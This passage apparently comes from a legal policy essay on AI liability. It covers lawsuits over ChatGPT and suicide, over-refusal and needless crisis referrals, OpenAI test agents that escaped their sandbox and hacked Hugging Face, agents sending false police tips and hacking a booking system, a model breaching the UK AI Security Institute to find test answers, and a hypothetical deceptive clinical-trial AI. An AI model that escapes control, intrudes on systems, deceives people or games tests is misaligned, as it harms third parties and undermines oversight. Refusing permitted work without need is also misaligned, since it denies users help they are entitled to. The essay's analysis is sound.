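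Internal documents could help show whether a lawsuit caused a change. If OpenAI approved the October retraining in June 2025, *Raine* didn't cause it, although the suit might have made it faster or larger. The plaintiffs can ask for project plans and budgets in discovery. But the clearest evidence that a company made a change because of a lawsuit would often be its lawyers' advice, which it can normally keep secret.

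Another sign that a lawsuit may have influenced a company is that it changed only the features that plaintiffs complained about. The Raines asked for age checks, parental controls and alerts to parents, and OpenAI has introduced a version of each. They also wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically, which OpenAI has not announced. The changes look like a partial response to the suit, but OpenAI may also have been responding to child safety groups and legislators, who wanted many of the same features.

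The test scores give some reason to doubt that the lawsuits caused the improvement. OpenAI's October retraining reduced failures on the suicide test from 23% to 9%, but it reduced failures on the psychosis and mania test from 73% to 8%. *Raine* was about suicide, and the first coordinated cases to allege that ChatGPT had caused delusions came in November, a month after the update. The psychosis and mania scores may have improved more just because OpenAI had trained its models to handle self-harm since early 2023, which left more room for improvement on the newer problem. OpenAI might also have expected to be sued over delusions, since the press was already reporting on them.

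The best study would compare companies that families had sued with companies they hadn't. Suppose a competitor nobody had sued reduced its failure rate on the same suicide test from 23% to 13% over the same months. OpenAI's rate fell by 14 percentage points, 10 of which would match the competitor's improvement, so only the other 4 could be attributed to the lawsuits. That could be an underestimate, because the competitor may have improved its model for fear of being sued next. In the medical device studies, when one manufacturer was sued, other makers of the same type of device also reacted.

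Nobody has published a comparison this precise. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all recently gotten better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, though all four still missed subtler signs of mental illness. No plaintiff in the suits described so far blames Claude for a death, so something besides lawsuits against each company probably contributed to the improvements.

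Lawsuits probably did affect the timing of OpenAI's announcements and the emphasis on teenagers. The case that they caused the retraining is much weaker.

### Over-refusal and defensive design

Critics of liability worry that it will make chatbots overcautious. A developer may have to pay when its model gives a dangerous answer, but someone the model wrongly refuses to help will rarely have a claim. The easiest legal protection may then be to add a disclaimer to every sensitive reply or to refuse the whole subject. Doctors respond to a similar incentive when they order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from malpractice suits.

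There is some evidence that ChatGPT has been too cautious since *Raine* was filed. In January 2026, five months after the filing, OpenAI acknowledged complaints about "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" and promised to make such responses less common. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although its experts thought none was needed. Some of these resources may have been only suggestions to see a doctor, which the testers also counted.

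But the share of crisis replies with a hotline fell, and OpenAI would probably have raised it if it had designed ChatGPT for Teens mainly to protect itself in court. A hotline number is easy to add, and OpenAI has already cited ChatGPT's referrals in its defence against the Raines. ChatGPT was giving some unneeded referrals and leaving out others that mattered, which looks more like poor calibration than a legal strategy.

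Customers also object to overcautious models. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* (Belanger, 2025) describes adult users' anger at the new restrictions. OpenAI promised to reduce refusals while it faced a growing number of lawsuits, which suggests that it took such complaints seriously. Customer pressure limits how far a popular chatbot can go in refusing difficult subjects, but it gives less protection to small groups of users, such as people who want to talk about suicidal feelings without being sent to a hotline every time.

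The reply to the critics is that disclaimers can't fix the most important failure in these lawsuits. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT gave good advice at the start of a conversation and became less safe as the conversation continued. Adding a hotline number doesn't help if the model later contradicts the advice to call it. On this view, a developer that wants to stop paying for such cases has to train its model to behave consistently over hundreds of messages.

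A developer can also limit harmful replies without retraining its model. It can end the conversation, as Character.AI did for minors, or block the worst replies with a classifier. It could also pass the conversation to a different model, although somebody would still have to train that model to handle it well. But long conversations with adults are a large part of what customers pay for in a companion app or a general chatbot. Cutting them short would be expensive, so retraining may be cheaper. Liability is therefore most likely to improve the model itself when the danger arises in conversations that the developer can't afford to give up.

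OpenAI's safety training also shows that a model can be cautious without refusing to answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions, which teaches the model to give a general or partial answer when a full one could be dangerous. For example, the model could explain to a student how overdoses damage the liver without giving a lethal dose. A court that treated any discussion of a dangerous subject as a defect would discourage this approach.

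### Alignment budgets and staffing

Budgets and staff numbers would be the most direct evidence that lawsuits were increasing investment in alignment. OpenAI's announcements about these changes include neither, and none links spending on alignment research to a lawsuit. The safety improvements therefore don't show whether OpenAI spent more in total or moved people from other safety work.

The number of clinicians who helped is the closest thing to a staffing figure. OpenAI reported working with more than 90 physicians in August 2025 and more than 170 clinicians by October. Some wrote model answers to difficult messages and others rated ChatGPT's replies, so they directly influenced how the model behaved. But they were advisers with other jobs, and the count doesn't measure their hours or include the engineers OpenAI assigned to the project.

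Most of this work also targeted particular harms. Teaching a model to recognise a suicidal user doesn't necessarily make it more honest about its own mistakes, or more reliable when it writes code without supervision. But some methods developed for the problems families sue over may reduce other risks too. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it might explore using techniques like its safety notes to detect biological or cyber threats.

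## Harms lawsuits miss, and laws that would change liability

A design-defect suit works best when a company has released a product and a particular person can show a serious injury. Many alignment failures don't fit this description. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

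### Who could sue over the Hugging Face intrusion

Strict product liability fits this incident poorly, mainly because OpenAI was still testing the models. Strict liability covers products that a business has put on the market, so an AI company can do some of its most dangerous work before design-defect law applies. Hugging Face wasn't a customer using the agents, but that alone wouldn't bar a claim, because California lets bystanders sue the maker of a defective product.

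Several parties could sue on other theories, though each faces an obstacle.

| Who could sue | Loss | Theory | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cost of investigating and repairing the damage | Anti-hacking laws or negligence | Proving what OpenAI knew, or recovering a purely financial loss |
| Businesses that rely on Hugging Face | Any lost income | Negligence | Recovering a purely financial loss |
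| People whose data the agents exposed | Risk of fraud | Negligence | No injury yet |
| An advocacy group | Staff time and money | California's Unfair Competition Law | No damages available |
| The state of California | Danger to the public | Public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law | Showing that OpenAI interfered with a public right |

The first suit came from an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants a court order but no damages, and that Hugging Face isn't a party. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

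LASST relies on a California anti-hacking law that covers people who "knowingly" enter a computer without permission. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the group alleges both that the agents knew they had no permission and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". Another California law, AB 316, bars developers from defending themselves by blaming the AI, but LASST still has to prove that somebody had the required knowledge. No court has decided whether a model's knowledge counts as its developer's.

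Carelessness would be easier to prove. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the warnings OpenAI had. Its monitoring raised an alert in late June, and staff let the test continue. Another alert on 5 July showed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the work two days later, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began three days after that.

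They argue that investigators should look at these decisions and ignore talk of "rogue" agents, which could help the company claim that nobody could have predicted the attack. That is sound advice for a lawyer trying to prove negligence, but the agents' behaviour matters too. If a model breaks into another company's servers to do better on a test, its training has gone wrong, and securing the test environment better wouldn't fix that.

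California sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

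The state's main theory is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. It doesn't depend on whether OpenAI sold anything or whether an individual victim can prove a loss. California used the theory successfully against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305m. But courts are wary of it because it could turn almost any risky business into a nuisance. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to the sale of opioids.

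The penalties may be trivial. California is asking for $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents would total $200,000 if the court counted each one once. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct. A court order could matter more than either payment. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. But an order that only forbids knowing and unauthorised access would mostly repeat existing law. To change OpenAI's testing, a judge would have to specify what the company must do before it runs such a test again.

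### Harms that leave no good plaintiff

Some agents cause trouble that nobody would sue over. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill out visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The behaviour was worrying, but the applications were incomplete and the tip went to spam, so the damages would be close to zero. The same goes for a model that makes millions of people slightly more confident in their mistakes.

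Lawsuits also tend to miss purely financial losses. Negligence law usually compensates people for injuries, damaged property, and the income lost as a result, but not a stranger who has lost only money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a huge leak forced thousands of residents out of the area. The Supreme Court of California rejected their negligence claims, partly because it saw no clear way to allow them without also allowing claims by the businesses' suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers.

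Agents could easily cause losses of this kind. Suppose an agent takes a hosting service offline for a day. The service spends $2m on repairs, and 5,000 businesses that depend on it lose $4,000 each. Even if the service recovers all of its repair costs, the developer pays $2m for $22m of harm, a payment rate of about 9%. In the earlier example, that rate was too low to justify any safety work under either negligence or strict liability.

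It may also be unclear who should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, who could blame the user, the business that built the agent, or the company that trained the model. Each of them could blame the others. If a human assistant had done this at work, the employer would normally be liable, even if it had supervised the assistant carefully. American law has no equivalent rule for AI agents, because a program can't commit a tort.

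Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, weaken the connection further. A user can retrain one to remove its refusals, then use it to defraud a stranger. Under §402A, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. The plaintiff can argue that the developer should have foreseen the change, since people routinely strip out refusals. But the person who made the change looks far more responsible, and may be impossible to find or too poor to pay. The developer can't withdraw the weights once they are public, so liability can influence its decisions only before release.

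The judgment-proof problem is worst for catastrophes, which could cost more than any developer owns. If a company with Anthropic's $131bn had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10tn of harm, the expected harm would be $10bn, but the company would expect to pay only $131m, about 1.3% of it. The company would pay no damages for a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed the plaintiffs.

### Making near misses expensive

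Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes charging developers for catastrophes before they happen. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he argues that training and deploying advanced AI creates risks for people who never agreed to bear them. He would make developers strictly liable for any resulting harm and require them to carry insurance. For risks too large to insure, he would add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

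One of Weil's examples is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives participants, and some are hurt. The victims can sue for their injuries, but ordinary damages don't account for the larger risk the developer took. It released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw might have done something much worse.

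Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1.1tn, and the developer could pay only $100bn of that. The other $1tn is uncollectable, and its expected value is $100m a year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance each year that the same flaw causes a small accident and the developer loses the resulting case. To make the developer bear the uncollectable part in advance, the punitive damages D in that case would have to satisfy:

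0.05 × D = $100m

So D would be $2bn. Without the punitive damages, a safety measure that halved both risks would save the developer only about $5m a year, the reduction in its expected liability for the catastrophe. With them, it would save about $55m a year, equal to the expected harm it would prevent. The punitive multiplier described earlier wouldn't have this effect, because the victims of the small accident may have been fully compensated.

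Weil would make these damages largest where the precautions that prevent the small accident would also do most to prevent the catastrophe. A developer would pay little or nothing extra for a car crash caused by a faulty sensor, but a lot extra if its model lied to patients, which would give the developer a reason to fix the deception in the model.

For the most extreme risks, no developer could pay the award this method requires. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10m, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $80bn. With the same 5% chance of a warning case, the award would have to be $1.6tn. But the method would still raise a developer's expected loss. A company with a 5% chance of losing $131bn in a warning case has an expected loss of about $6.6bn. Without the near-miss rule, it would have only a one-in-a-million chance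 of losing the same $131bn, an expected loss of $131,000.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

Current law doesn't allow awards like this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the small accident caused $1m of harm, a $2bn award would be 2,000 times that. The Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Legislators could set out the formula in a statute, which would at least give developers fair warning. A penalty paid to the state might be safer from constitutional challenge.

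Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of a thousand or more. In the example, putting the risk at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would raise the award from $2bn to $20bn. A legislature or an expert agency could set the probability in advance, but then the proposal would depend on the sort of regulator that liability is supposed to make less necessary.

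To safety researchers, the most serious objection to Weil's rule should be that companies would publish fewer near misses if publishing one could cost them $2bn. The public knows about the Hugging Face intrusion mainly from OpenAI's reports, an outside review that OpenAI cooperated with, and Hugging Face's account. Weil's rule would therefore have to come with a duty to report incidents and heavy penalties for hiding them. Kahn reports that in October the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose known incidents immediately. That order doesn't help much with incidents a company avoids looking for.

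Near misses may also not provide a usable case. The false murder tip wasted a little police time but caused no injury that could support punitive damages. And a very capable deceptive model might make no small mistakes before a large one.

Commentators also disagree about whether courts could impose strict liability without new legislation, by extending the rule on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that this doctrine already fits advanced AI. It mentions a model that tried to breach the UK AI Security Institute's own systems to find answers to an impossible test. Weil accepts that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be a big change in the law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI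 makers if they see AI as socially useful.

Calo is probably right about chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use. The case for calling an activity abnormally dangerous is stronger for the kind of testing that led to the intrusion. Very few companies run hundreds of agents with advanced hacking skills, so this testing easily meets the usual requirement that the activity be uncommon. A court could treat it as abnormally dangerous without ruling on ChatGPT.

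Strict liability could also discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan discusses this problem in connection with misuse. Kahn warns that strict liability might curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for harm done by its customers' apps may prefer to build and control those apps itself.

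### Protecting developers that meet a standard

Dean Ball proposes shielding certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI models. A government body would license private organisations to set safety standards and inspect developers, and developers could choose whether to join. If an organisation proved too lax, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

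In his newsletter post *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball argues that software has long been implicitly protected from liability because most tort law concerns physical harm. He thinks removing that protection could bring software's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". He also has a point about clarity, because a jury decides after a death whether a developer did enough, while an inspector could tell the developer before release that its model fails in long conversations.

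As with any clear legal standard, developers may do only the minimum required. If several organisations compete to certify the same few companies, they also have a reason to be lenient. A government may hesitate to revoke a licence, though the threat is strong in theory, if doing so would expose a major AI company to thousands of lawsuits at once.

The effect of Ball's plan would also depend on how it defines "misuse." OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, so a broad definition could end the suicide cases, while a narrow one would not affect them. No sensible definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, since no customer was involved. The plan could therefore coexist with strict liability for a company's own agents.

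A narrower bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors rely on their models. The developer would have to publish information about what the model can do and how it should behave. Developers would pay for less of the harm their models cause, but professionals, who would still be liable, would have better information for choosing a model.

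Negligence law already gives weight to standards without making compliance a complete defence. According to Lawfare, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and breaking a safety statute can be conclusive. But following common practice doesn't always protect a defendant. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tugs had such radios, writing that a whole industry may have lagged behind.

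That principle would matter in a suit over AI agents. Johnson reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. Even if OpenAI showed that its rivals did much the same, a jury could still find them all careless. Under a safe harbour, that common practice might have been certified.

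### What the new laws and bills would change

Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic have proposed to strengthen or weaken particular links between a harm and a developer's conduct.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main link affected |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Makes it easier to prove product status, defect and causation |
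| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made causation easier to prove in negligence-type claims |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025; not law | Would settle that AI systems are products |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Would make developers pay for harm to strangers |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Lapsed when Congress ended in January 2025 | Would have removed the Section 230 defence |
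| White House framework | Recommendations to Congress, March 2026 | Would weaken liability for other people's unlawful use |

The EU directive helps injured individuals the most. They don't have to prove carelessness, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, causation, or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. These presumptions, which the company can rebut, would help a family that has a damaging transcript but can't explain how the model produced it.

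The directive also treats medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. It doesn't let a company reduce what it owes because a third party contributed to the harm, which would help a claimant like Suzanne Adams's estate. But the injured person's own fault can still reduce the award, so families of users who killed themselves would face much the same argument as in California.

European courts will also face a version of the mushroom-guide problem. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive covers software, but its preamble says that information is not a product. A chatbot developer will probably argue that its model's bad advice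 is information, and the claimant will answer that the software generated it.

The directive does little about the harms in this section. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face couldn't, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company can escape liability if scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers may use this defence often, because people understand so little about why models behave as they do.

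The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap. It concerned fault-based claims, which, depending on the country, can cover businesses and some losses that product law leaves out. Once a claimant had shown that a developer broke a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission gave up on the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants whom the product directive doesn't cover must rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

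The AI LEAD Act, a US bill from senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue. Developers could no longer avoid product liability by arguing that a chatbot is a service, and the bill would restrict contract terms that limit liability. It would do less to help plaintiffs prove a defect, since under its main design claim they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

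The SAFE AI Act draft addresses the problem of agents much more directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A victim like Hugging Face might then not have to argue over whether an unreleased model is a product. The draft's effect on developers' conduct would depend on whether victims could recover purely financial losses and whether developers could pay for the largest harms. The Hugging Face incident seems to have increased support for such a rule. On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

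Hawley also proposed a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to remove Section 230 immunity in claims involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it quickly in December 2023. Reviving the bill would now matter less, because courts already seem unlikely to apply Section 230 to most generated text. It would save plaintiffs time and legal fees, but it couldn't remove the First Amendment defence.

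### Federal moves to override state law

Nearly all suits against chatbot developers depend on state law, so Congress could do more to end them than to help them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That November, supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general signed a letter opposing it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365, which set out a plan to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state's tort law, though it can direct federal lawyers to sue the state.

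In its March 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", as Tran reports. Under the framework, states could keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

If Congress enacted that wording, the suits over the Florida State shooting would be at serious risk of failing, because they seek to hold OpenAI liable for a gunman's crime. A suit over a suicide would be at less risk, since suicide isn't a crime and the user isn't obviously a third party. The wording probably wouldn't protect OpenAI from claims over the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company was running the agents itself.

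The line would be hard to draw in other cases. Suppose a stalker uses a chatbot that has encouraged his delusions about an ex-girlfriend. His stalking is unlawful use by a third party, but the encouragement is arguably a defect in the model. Tran expects this uncertainty to influence state legislators before a court considers it. A narrow rule, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a crisis procedure, would probably survive a legal challenge. A developer could more easily attack a duty to keep monitoring a model and adapt its safeguards, by arguing that it punishes developers for what users do. States might therefore pass more laws requiring crisis procedures and fewer regulating how models behave.

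By early December 2026, Congress hadn't enacted the framework. According to Transformer, none of the three major frontier AI proposals before Congress, including the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws.
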